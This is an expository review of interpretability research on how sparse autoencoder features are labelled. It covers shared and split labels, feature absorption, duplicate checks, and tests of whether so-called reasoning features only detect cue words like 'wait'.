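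Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's software. If the marks in inactive passages fell at random, the shortcut would score .880, which is not reliably better than the models. The models don't seem to use the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also removed the shortcut by cutting new passages at random points. One scorer's predictions then correlated at .331 with the real activity when it had the right labels and at .013 when Chen shuffled them. The labels therefore carry information, but a score of .838 alone doesn't prove it.

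### 722 features and 235 labels

McCann, an independent researcher, reanalysed labels that people had written for 722 features of two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Samuel Marks and colleagues had published the labels with their work on "sparse feature circuits", networks of features that together produce a particular behaviour. The labels average three words. Only 235 are distinct, and 82.1 per cent of the features share a label with at least one other. The table shows some of the most common labels.

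| Label | Features | Places in the models |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |

The 101 features called "plural nouns" differ from one another. According to the annotators' optional notes, some are active in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages, while others predict particular words such as "are" and "were". But only 70 of the 722 features have a note, so for most features a reader has only the label.

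### How much a label narrows the choice

McCann measures how far a label helps someone pick out one feature from the whole collection. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes/no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking one feature out of eight takes three such questions, because log₂ 8 = 3. The measure is

information in the labels = log₂(number of features) − average of log₂(number of features with the same label)

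where the average runs over all features. Suppose that four of the eight features share the label "plural nouns", two share "she", and the other two have labels of their own. Someone who reads "plural nouns" still needs two more questions, someone who reads "she" needs one, and the remaining two labels settle the matter. The average is (4 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 8 = 1.25, so the labels supply 1.75 of the 3 bits.

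For the real collection, the labels supply 6.65 of 9.50 bits, or 70 per cent. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

Labels score higher on this measure for being different, whether or not they describe what the features do. Numbering the features from 1 to 722 would supply all 9.50 bits, but a reader would learn nothing about plural nouns from the numbers. Category names always supply fewer bits because several features share each name. The maximum for 235 labels is log₂ 235, or 7.88 bits, and these labels reach 84 per cent of that.

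McCann also writes that ignoring shared labels inflates the reported interpretability of features by about a third of the bits needed to identify one. Pipelines report accuracies and correlations, not bits, so subtracting 30 per cent from a published score would not correct it.

### Checking the figures

McCann reports that each label covers 3.07 features on average (722 features ÷ 235 labels). This average gives the label "plural nouns" the same weight as a label that occurs once, but a feature picked at random is much more likely to come from a large group. The average number of other features that share its label is the sum of n(n − 1) over all groups, where n is the size of the group, divided by 722. The 15 largest groups alone contribute 19.8, and the smaller ones bring the total to about 21.

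The label "plural nouns" contributes 14 of the 21 (101 × 100 ÷ 722). A feature with any other label shares it with about eight others on average, which is still a lot. Half of all features carry one of just 20 labels.

According to the preprint, the 101 features span 18 layers, but its table counts combinations of a layer and a component. Each layer has several components, such as attention, which moves information between tokens, and the part that processes each token separately. With three components per layer, 18 combinations could come from as few as six layers.

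The size of the collection is also inconsistent. McCann gives 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which makes 746, not 722. Even if all 24 missing features had unique labels, the share of features with a shared label would fall only from 82.1 to 79.5 per cent.

McCann counts two labels as the same only if their wording matches exactly, so "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels, although they seem to mean much the same thing. Wulff and Mata, who compared labels by meaning, would probably have grouped the 41 features together. By that broader definition, McCann's figures overstate how many features the labels distinguish.

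### Why ordinary scoring misses a shared label

Suppose feature F is active on the names of warships and feature G on the names of merchant ships, and a language model labels both "ship names". A researcher tests each label on 50 passages in which the feature is active and 50 random passages in which it isn't. Using the label, the scorer correctly classifies all 50 active passages and, because random passages seldom mention ships, perhaps 49 of the 50 random ones. The label scores (50/50 + 49/50) ÷ 2 = .99 for both features, so the researcher has no reason to look for a better label.

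McCann supports the argument with a short proof. If two features have the same label and are active in exactly the same test passages, any score that depends only on labels and activity must be the same for both. McCann admits the proof is trivial in form. It also doesn't cover cases like the warships, because two features that are always active together don't need different descriptions of what they respond to.

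Such scoring takes credit away from a label whenever it fits a passage where the feature is inactive, so McCann goes too far in calling it blind "by construction" to whether a label singles out a feature. Labels that name common things lose credit more often. Most 32-token passages contain a plural noun, for example. If a feature responded to plural nouns only in scientific writing, a scorer given the label "plural nouns" would answer "yes" to nearly every passage, and the label would do little better than chance at detection.

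The same label would score better under fuzzing, because the marked tokens in the active passages would be plural nouns and the randomly marked tokens in the inactive ones mostly wouldn't. Paulo and colleagues warn that labels that identify the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. Ordinary scoring is therefore most likely to miss a shared label when researchers use fuzzing, or when the label names something rare.

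### The discrimination score

McCann's remedy is to test each label against the features that are easiest to confuse with its own. To score the label of feature F, a researcher would

1. find the features whose activity is most similar to F's, using the number of passages in which both are active divided by the number in which at least one is;
2. for each of these neighbours, collect pairs of passages, one in which only F is active and one in which only the neighbour is;
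3. give a language model F's label and ask how likely F is to be active in each passage;
4. calculate the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher probability to F's own passage.

In the example, the label "ship names" gives the model no reason to choose a passage about HMS Victory over one about an oil tanker, so the model should be right about half the time, a score of about .50. With the label "warship names", it should be right nearly every time.

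The formula should count ties as half correct. It currently counts a pair as correct only if the probability for F's passage is strictly higher, so a model that gave both passages a probability of .90 would score 0 instead of .50. In the preprint, McCann estimates that this score takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score, which may be too high. Eight neighbours with four pairs each require 64 judgements, while a detection score can easily use 100.

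A low discrimination score can have causes other than a poor label. If F and its neighbour are active in nearly the same passages, few suitable pairs exist, and perhaps no description would distinguish the two features. McCann hasn't yet tried the score on any features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar test on GPT-2 features. The test's inactive passages include random ones and up to 50 in which a feature with a similar direction is active. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests the other's.

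McCann also offers a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of .95 for "plural nouns", which 101 features share, would become .0094. The penalty depends more on how a label is worded than on how vague it is. The score for a feature labelled "promotes plural verbs" is divided by 18, but the divisor would have been 41 if the annotators had used the same words for this label and a similar one, even though the features would be unchanged.

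### Does the shared label mislead anyone?

The collection was likely to contain repeated labels because researchers who study circuits select features that help a model do a particular task. Judging by the labels, much of this work seems to have concerned whether a verb should be singular or plural. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 contain "singular" or "plural", and those 13 cover 307 features, or 43 per cent of the total. Features that help a model choose between "is" and "are" will include many that respond to plural nouns. The labels supply 61.8 per cent of the possible information for Gemma and 80.9 per cent for Pythia. McCann similarly attributes this difference largely to more of the Gemma features coming from the same conceptual area.

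McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more, since language models see less of each feature's activity than the annotators did. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from 2,000 features sampled from one layer of the model Llama 3.1 8B. The study looked for features with very different directions but similar descriptions. The rate of these collisions was 15.92 per cent for Neuronpedia's standard labels, 6.66 per cent for labels by the stronger model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.74 per cent for labels from a model trained for the purpose in that study. The overlap therefore depends heavily on which model writes the labels. These rates aren't comparable with McCann's 82.1 per cent, which counts exact repeats of wording.

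The standard labels for two of these features were "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". He and colleagues trained a model to produce descriptions from which another model could write texts that strongly activated the feature. Their model described one feature as HTML and CSS elements, especially for styling and layout, and the other as code for setting up and changing databases. Because the training rewards the single strongest activation, a description could do well by naming one good trigger and leaving out everything else that activates the feature. The result still counts against McCann's suggestion that optimising labels for prediction will tend to make them generic, since whether this happens seems to depend on what researchers reward.

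A second objection is that features in different layers may share a label because they detect the same information. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. McCann treats features in different layers as certainly distinct, because each SAE feature belongs to one layer. But language models usually keep a running vector for each token, and every layer adds its results to that vector. If an early layer records that a noun is plural, later layers can read the same record, and SAEs in several layers may each find it. Calling all of these features "plural nouns" would then not be misleading. McCann acknowledges in the preprint's limitations that some repetition may be harmless in this way.

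This can't explain all the repetition. The ten "she" features are in one place, as are the nine "he" features, and the 101 "plural nouns" features average between five and six per place. Features in the same place could still be duplicates. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends looking for duplicates by comparing features' directions and checking whether they are active together. Researchers can follow a feature through several layers with a crosscoder, which rebuilds the activations of those layers from a single dictionary. McCann worked only from the labels and notes and ran none of these checks, so nobody yet knows how many different things the 101 features respond to.

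The third objection, which follows from Gardiner's definition of the jingle fallacy, is that a shared label does no harm if readers take it as the name of a category, like "history" on a library shelf. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes its own feature labels as "brief interpretability anchors", not definitive names.

Someone could easily mistake such a label for the name of a single feature, though. Suppose a researcher suppresses a feature called "plural nouns", finds that the model still writes "the dogs are", and concludes that the model doesn't use plural nouns to choose its verbs. That conclusion is wrong if dozens of other features with the same label still influence the verb. Two teams that studied different features could also seem to contradict each other by reporting different effects of "the plural nouns feature". McCann recommends reading any such claim as a claim about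 one of the features with that label. This is good advice, but although the preprint shows that the label is ambiguous, it gives no example of a published study that went wrong for this reason and doesn't establish how often that has happened.

### Similar scores for untrained models

An accurate label may also describe something that the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of those models with all the learned parameters replaced by random numbers. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model label them, and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

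A control experiment replaced the vector for each token in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores fell nearly to chance. This suggests why randomised models do so well. A randomised network still converts a given word into the same numbers every time, and its later layers transform those numbers consistently. A feature can therefore respond reliably to "dogs" in a network that has learned nothing about dogs or plurals, and a label naming that word will be accurate.

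Heap and colleagues found a difference that doesn't show up in the scores. Features in the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained models were less tied to single tokens. The gap in scores between trained and randomised models was also wider in small models such as Pythia 70M, the source of part of McCann's collection. Heap and colleagues accept that some SAE features clearly reflect what a model has learned, and they recommend that researchers routinely compare their scores with those from a randomised model.

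The label "plural nouns" could describe two different features. One might be active on almost any plural noun, including rare ones, and help the model choose "are" over "is". The other might be active on only a few common words, such as "people" and "years", and have no effect on the verb. If most of the test passages used common words, the label could score well for both features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that a good score shows that a description predicts a feature's activity in new text, but doesn't confirm the feature's causal role in the model. To learn whether a plural-noun feature affects verbs, a researcher has to change its strength and see whether the verbs change.

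### Several things called "feature"

The word "feature", like the labels, is used for different things. Joshi and colleagues list four kinds of object that researchers who study the inside of neural networks call features, and a fifth from a neighbouring field.

| What "feature" can refer to | How many there are |
|---|---|
| A neuron, which is one number in the activation vector | As many as the vector has numbers |
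| A direction in activation space | Unlimited |
| An entry in an SAE's dictionary | As many as the researchers chose when they designed the SAE |
| A part of a circuit that contributes to some behaviour | Depends on the behaviour |
| A hidden factor that produced the data | Unknown, since the factor lies outside the model |

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an early discussion of how networks represent more properties than they have neurons, had already described the term "feature" as hard to define. It considers defining a feature as any function of the input, which is too broad, or as a property that people can interpret, which excludes properties that people don't yet understand. The last definition it suggests is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

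These meanings can produce disagreements that are only about words. Suppose one researcher finds a direction in a model's activations whose removal stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Another searches an SAE's dictionary and finds no entry that is active only when the model refuses. The first might report that the model has "a refusal feature" and the second that it doesn't, and both could be right.

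McCann's claim about layers also depends on what "feature" means. If a feature is an entry in a dictionary, entries in two layers are two features by definition, but if it is a property of the input, many of the 101 entries might represent one feature. Researchers can avoid this confusion by identifying the exact entry they studied. *Beyond the Black Box* gives the model, the SAE and the entry's index number, so the short label is only an aid to the reader.

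## Different labels for split and overlapping features

The 101 "plural nouns" features shared one label. Researchers can also give one feature several labels, and may then commit the jangle fallacy by mistaking it for several features.

### How one feature can get several names

One cause is the size of the dictionary. Where a small dictionary has a single feature for mathematical text, a larger one may have separate features for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites an early example involving base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary characters. One base64 feature became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text. If one team studies the small dictionary and reports that a model relies on a "base64" feature, while another studies the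 large one and reports a "digits in encoded files" feature, readers might think the teams had found two mechanisms.

Split features are hard to detect from the quality of their labels. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, larger dictionaries generally have features that are easier to interpret individually, but they can be worse at isolating a concept unless their design has a built-in hierarchy. Each label may therefore look better even as more of the labels describe parts of the same thing.

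Two features with nearly the same direction can also get different labels because the language model describing them saw different passages. If both features respond to complaints, but the passages for one come mostly from hotel reviews and those for the other from emails to airlines, the labels might be "hotels" and "air travel". *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that different language models often give contradictory descriptions of even a single feature, so near-duplicates can easily get them too. Similar labels are still some evidence that two features match. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the more closely features from separate training runs matched, the more similar their descriptions tended to be.

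A third cause is that researchers look for directions with different methods. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property chosen in advance. A linear probe has a direction, as an SAE feature does, but researchers name the probe after its training examples and the feature after the passages that activate it. A probe trained to tell contracts from novels might be called "legal language", while an SAE feature with the same direction might be called "formal tone".

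Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found something similar when they studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They described each sentence by the recipient's name, the repeated name and the order of the names. To get a direction for each value of these properties, they averaged the activations over the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. When they described the sentences by a different set of properties, the new directions were largely the old ones in another form. Someone who saw only the two lists of properties could have mistaken them for two discoveries. None of these studies reports a published mistake of this kind, so nobody knows how common it is.

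### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used activations from Gemma 2 2B to train a probe for each letter of the alphabet to detect words that begin with it. They then looked for the SAE feature closest to each probe. One or two features usually stood out for each letter, but no SAE's features classified words as well as the probes did.

In one SAE, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S", and it scored .81 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. But it did not activate on the word "short", which the model can spell. Feature 1085 activated instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, so anyone who read the passages that activate it most strongly would label it "short".

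Chanin and colleagues showed that feature 1085 had replaced feature 6510 as the source of the "starts with S" direction for the word "short". Its direction had a cosine similarity of only .12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 normally does on the words it responds to, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero lowered the model's score for S, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 points. No other feature had an effect of as much as half a point. When the researchers first removed the part of feature 1085 along the probe's direction, setting the rest to zero made no significant difference.

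This is called feature absorption. A reader who sees the labels "starts with S" and "short" would assume that the "short" feature has nothing to do with spelling, which is a jangle. The case also contains a jingle, because the probe and feature 6510 are both labeled "starts with S" but give different results for "short".

Absorption happens because it reduces the total strength of the active features, which SAE training penalises. Suppose a quarter of the words in a text begin with S, and a fifth of those are "short". If an SAE has one feature for words beginning with S and another for "short", and both match their labels, "short" activates both at a strength of 1, and every other S-word activates only the first. The average strength per word is .20 × 1 + .05 × 2 = .30. If the "short" feature's direction includes the S direction, the S feature can be inactive on "short", and the average falls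 to .25. The SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly either way. Many SAEs keep every direction at a length of 1, which would raise the combined feature's strength to 1.41 and the average to .27, still below .30.

Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this result and tested it on artificial data built from four known directions. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the general direction into the specific one. Absorption was weaker but still present when the specific direction occurred alone 5 per cent of the time, so it doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

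Automated interpretability is likely to miss this, because "short" never appears among the active words for feature 6510 and random test passages will seldom contain it. The gap can matter to anyone who relies on the feature. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name the wrong first letter by switching off the feature for the right letter and switching on one for another letter. With the best SAEs this often worked, but the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since switching off feature 6510 has no effect on a word for which it is already inactive.

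### How often absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. They counted a word as absorbed if the letter's main features were all inactive, the probe still classified the word correctly, and one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate, which is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly, was higher in larger dictionaries and in SAEs that use fewer features at once. The rate probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out words on which the main feature is weakly active or several other features replace it.

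Later researchers have mostly used a simpler score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains that if a concept's main feature misses 3 of 10 cases and other features cover those 3, absorption is 30 per cent. The first four rows below come from *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) and the last two from *C²R* (2026). A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a model component's output instead of rebuilding activations.

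| Network trained on Gemma 2 2B | Layer | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 10 | 36.3% |
| SAE | 14 | 33.1% |
| Skip transcoder | 10 | 28.6% |
| Skip transcoder | 14 | 25.0% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 12 | 19.9% |
| SAE trained to reduce absorption | 12 | 4.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, and the first two are averages of values with a spread of about 20 points. Still, an ordinary first-letter feature in this model seems to lose between a fifth and a third of its words to other features. Better training can greatly reduce this absorption, but the setting that brought it down to 4.3 per cent gave slightly less interpretable features than the ordinary SAE. Absorption was 17.3 per cent in the setting with the most interpretable features.

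First letters suit this test because it is clear which words begin with S. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, where deciding what a feature should respond to takes more judgement.

The word "absorption" has itself acquired a second meaning. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for cases in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. In Chanin and colleagues' sense, a specific feature takes over from a general one, whereas here the general direction replaces the specific ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this is cheaper when

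penalty per active feature > α² × k ÷ (k − 1)

where k is the number of specific concepts present and α measures how far each one departs from the shared direction. Separate features cost k penalties. A shared direction costs one penalty plus an error of α² for each concept. With three fruits and an α of .4, the two cost the same at a penalty of .24, and above that the shared direction wins. One researcher looking for the model's "apple" feature and another looking for its "banana" feature might then pick the same dictionary entry and give it two names.

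### The "sta" and "state" features

Kim and colleagues built a program, also called DECODE, to help people look for failures like these. They tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with 20 passages and descriptions from three language models. Three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability used it for about two hours each. They first compared pairs of features with similar directions and judged whether each pair divided a concept sensibly. Then they judged whether the descriptions of individual features fitted the passages. If not, they decided whether the language models had missed a spelling pattern, missed the context, or been given a feature with no coherent pattern. A classifier learned from their decisions and labelled the features they hadn't seen.

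In one pair, feature 13143 was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and feature 13256 on "state". Each description looked sound on its own. "References to 'state'" fairly describes the second feature, and the passages for the first do not show that a word is missing. One of the experts noticed only after reading the two sets of passages side by side that feature 13143 seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". The expert judged the boundary arbitrary and labelled the pair "incoherent splitting".

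This looks like the same pattern as "starts with S" and "short", but the evidence is weaker. A separate feature for "state" isn't strange in itself, since the word is common and has meanings of its own, but the hole in feature 13143 is suspicious. The expert had only the passages, so could not test whether feature 13256 has taken over the "sta" direction. That would require removing the direction and seeing what changes in the model's output, as Chanin and colleagues did.

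Incoherent splitting was rare by this count. The three experts put 57, 18 and 42 features in that category, at most 0.35 per cent of the total. But they probably missed many cases. One of the study's authors, with help from a language model, spent longer on 233 of the features, and each expert had caught only 23 to 44 per cent of those the author called incoherent splits. The experts also saw only pairs with a cosine similarity above .40, which could exclude pairs like "starts with S" and "short", since the "short" feature had so little in common with the S probe.

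The low count is consistent with the much higher absorption scores, because an absorption score is the share of a feature's words on which other features activate instead. A single "starts with S" feature could lose a third of its words to dozens of other features even if most features in the dictionary have nothing to do with first letters.

### Three checks that can disagree

Researchers can check whether two features are duplicates by comparing their directions, the texts that activate them, and their effects on the model's output. Comparing directions takes the least work. For a whole dictionary, *Tree SAE* (2026) describes averaging each feature's highest cosine similarity to any other. A high average suggests that several features carry the same information. Leask and colleagues found that direction is a good guide to activity in two GPT-2 dictionaries. Among pairs with a cosine similarity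 above .5, that similarity accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how similarly the features activated across texts.

This invented example shows how the checks can conflict. Feature J, labelled "invoices", has the direction (0.8, 0.6), and feature K, labelled "payment reminders", has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Each feature has a strength of 10 when active. In a test set, each is active in 40 passages, including 4 where both are active. The model's score for the word "due" is the sum of the two numbers in the activation vector, and its score for "overdue" is the second number minus the first.

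| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | .8 × .6 + .6 × .8 | Similarity of .96 |
| Activating texts | 4 ÷ (40 + 40 − 4) | Overlap of .05 |
| Effect on "due" | 10 × (.8 + .6) and 10 × (.6 + .8) | J adds 14, K adds 14 |
| Effect on "overdue" | 10 × (.6 − .8) and 10 × (.8 − .6) | J subtracts 2, K adds 2 |

J and K have similar directions, which suggests they are duplicates, but they are active in mostly different texts, which suggests they are unrelated, and their effects depend on the word. The low overlap is the weakest of this evidence because an SAE gains little from using two similar features on the same passage, so the parts of a split concept will often be active in different texts, as with "sta" and "state". Someone who wants the model to stop mentioning due dates should treat J and K as one feature and suppress both, but should keep them separate when trying to explain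 why the model writes "overdue".

High overlap can also mislead, by making two different features look like the same one. A "Christmas" feature and a "snow" feature might be active in most of the same passages but affect different words. In the real case of "short", two features have similar effects on one task even though one lies far from the probe's direction. Comparing effects on output is usually the best check because it measures what the model does, but a researcher can test only some of the possible outputs.

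Researchers also choose the cutoffs for how similar two features' directions must be. Leask and colleagues treated features in different dictionaries as counterparts above a cosine similarity of .7 for GPT-2 but .4 for Gemma, based on what seemed to work for each model. A pair at .55 would therefore count as counterparts in Gemma but not in GPT-2.

### Splits that mark real distinctions

Many splits are harmless. Chanin and colleagues found two features for words beginning with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. Both labels are accurate, and both features are easy to find. They detected such splits by checking whether a probe using two features classified the words clearly better than a probe using one. Some users will want the single broad feature and others the two narrow ones, just as some psychologists want a score for conscientiousness and others a score for each facet.

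Larger dictionaries also capture information that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues tested this by inserting features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A feature that carries new information should make the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of activations more accurate, while one that repeats existing information should make it less accurate, because the SAE then adds the same information twice. Both happened, and features with a similarity below .7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve accuracy.

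In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (43 per cent) had no close counterpart in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure". When it was active, error rose by .589 in the smaller dictionary and by .293 in the larger one. Labels for these 657 features describe something new rather than renaming old features. The other 57 per cent resembled features in the smaller dictionary, so a new label for one of them is more likely to be a new name for an old feature.

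### Whether "the same feature" has one answer

All these checks assume that a model has a definite number of features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features can be broken into smaller ones). They doubt that SAEs of any size find such a set. Stitching showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and another experiment suggested that the features in larger ones weren't atomic.

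Their simplest example is a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" feature. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution even though it contains no new information.

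If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and equally strong, "blue square" has a cosine similarity of .71 to each. By the GPT-2 cutoff of .7, it is a counterpart of both, even though they have a similarity of 0 to each other. Counterparts therefore can't always be the same feature, because two things that are the same as a third must be the same as each other.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real model, GPT-2, by training a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A feature for rugby broke down into sport, Ireland and words beginning with R, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model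 picked the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

The experiment shows that many features can be usefully broken down, but it does not show that the parts are the model's real units. The second SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. The researchers also chose its size, and another size might have given different parts. Even at a fixed size, repeated training on the same data produces partly different dictionaries. Song and colleagues, however, reached an average match of .80 with a design that fixes how many features can be active.

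Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. If they are right, some disputes about whether two labels name one feature have no answer until someone specifies the dictionary and the purpose. Other cases are easy to decide. Two features from their GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries had a cosine similarity of .99, responded strongly to the same inputs and made similar words more likely. Giving them different names and counting them as separate discoveries would be a jangle fallacy by any of these standards.

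## Features named after reasoning, truth and sycophancy

Labels such as "short" and "plural nouns" are narrow, and anyone can check them against a few passages. Researchers have also named features and other directions inside language models after reasoning, truth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Readers can easily take these words to mean more than the researchers tested. Someone who hears that a model has a "truth direction" may use it as a lie detector on any subject, even if the evidence comes only from sentences about cities.

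Researchers can test a broad label by comparing it with a narrower one that fits the same evidence. For example, a feature that is active on worked solutions to mathematics problems might respond to reasoning, or only to words that often appear in those solutions, such as "wait" or "let's".

| | Contains "wait" or "let's" | Contains neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Text works through a problem** | Both labels predict activity | Only "reasoning" predicts activity |
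| **Text does not** | Only "cue words" predicts activity | Neither label predicts activity |

If most test passages fit both labels or neither, both labels will get a high description score. Only passages that fit one label but not the other can distinguish them, much as psychologists need evidence of discriminant validity to tell two constructs apart.

Researchers can also test a label by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, and seeing how the output changes. This can show that the direction affects behaviour, but several labels may fit the change equally well.

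### How researchers choose "reasoning" features

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Several research teams have looked for "reasoning features" by searching for SAE features that are more active on such text than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether features chosen this way deserve the name. They required a reasoning feature to respond to reasoning, ignore phrases that merely accompany it, and stay active when the same reasoning is worded differently.

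They compared ordinary web text with two collections of reasoning text, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written-out reasoning. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest strength in each piece. They ranked the features by how much stronger they were on average in reasoning text than in web text, measured in standard deviations, and kept the top 100 as candidates. The average difference for these candidates ranged from .68 to 1.04 standard deviations. A feature that detects only the word "wait" could also separate the two kinds of text this clearly.

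The study covered six open models: two sizes of Gemma 3, two of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, and a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Combining models, layers and text collections gave 22 configurations.

### Inserted words and rewritten texts

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that activated it most in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into web text. They varied the method, for example by putting three words at the start or scattering them through the passage. In each configuration, between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates became noticeably more active. The table adds up the results for 14 configurations across both Gemma 3 models and the DeepSeek model, counting a feature once for each configuration in which it appears.

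| Largest rise after inserting words | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least .8 standard deviations | 614 | 44% |
| .5 to .8 | 167 | 12% |
| .2 to .5 | 255 | 18% |
| Less than .2, or not statistically reliable | 364 | 26% |

The lowest threshold favors the "cue words" label, because the researchers counted the strongest result from several insertion methods, and one of them could pass .2 by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the 614 large rises. A defender of the "reasoning" label could still object that a model that reads "Wait, let's" in a recipe may expect reasoning to follow, and that a feature representing this expectation would also become more active.

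Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the 364 remaining candidates using Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. Gemini proposed what each feature might be detecting and wrote two kinds of text to test it. Some texts contained no reasoning but imitated its style, such as a complaint that begins "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine". Others restated passages of reasoning in different words. A text without reasoning counted against a feature if it activated the feature at more than half its highest strength on the original passages. A reworded passage counted against it if the strength fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find examples.

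None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the researchers were highly confident that 236 of them responded to something else. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This is good evidence against calling any of these features "reasoning" without qualification. It is weaker evidence that they have nothing to do with reasoning, because a determined opponent with ten attempts can fool many useful detectors. Researchers could run the same procedure on features with undisputed labels, such as one for French text. If those features failed as often, the test would be too strict to provide much evidence about reasoning in particular.

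Ma and colleagues also concede that their results don't rule out features that respond to both cue words and reasoning, or reasoning that a model spreads over many features. They recommend treating a difference in activity as a hypothesis about what a feature represents.

### Why sparsity might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. In their simplified model, the activations for reasoning text have two parts. One is a cue, such as "wait", which always has the same direction. The other is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and choice of steps, which is spread over many directions. The SAE's penalty on strength subtracts a fixed amount from every entry and sets entries smaller than that amount to zero.

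Suppose the cue has a strength of 1 and the varying part also has a total strength of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions. Each direction then has a strength of .1, because √(100 × .1²) = 1. If the penalty subtracts .2 from each entry, the cue keeps a strength of .8 and the other 100 entries fall to zero. If the varying part had covered only four directions, each would have started at .5 and kept .3. The SAE loses the varying part because it is spread out, even though the dictionary contains every direction needed to represent it. This differs from feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one.

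The argument depends on the cue being the only thing all the reasoning texts have in common. If their activations also shared a direction for reasoning, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as the cue's. The model therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that has no common direction, but it doesn't show that reasoning lacks one. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

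### Steering "reasoning" features

The best evidence for reasoning features comes from earlier studies in which steering them made models reason at greater length and with more confidence. Ma and colleagues reply that steering a feature for the word "wait" could have the same effect. The model would write "wait" more often, and might then check its work because it has learned that checking usually follows that word. The feature would be useful for controlling the model, but it would be wrong to label it a reasoning feature.

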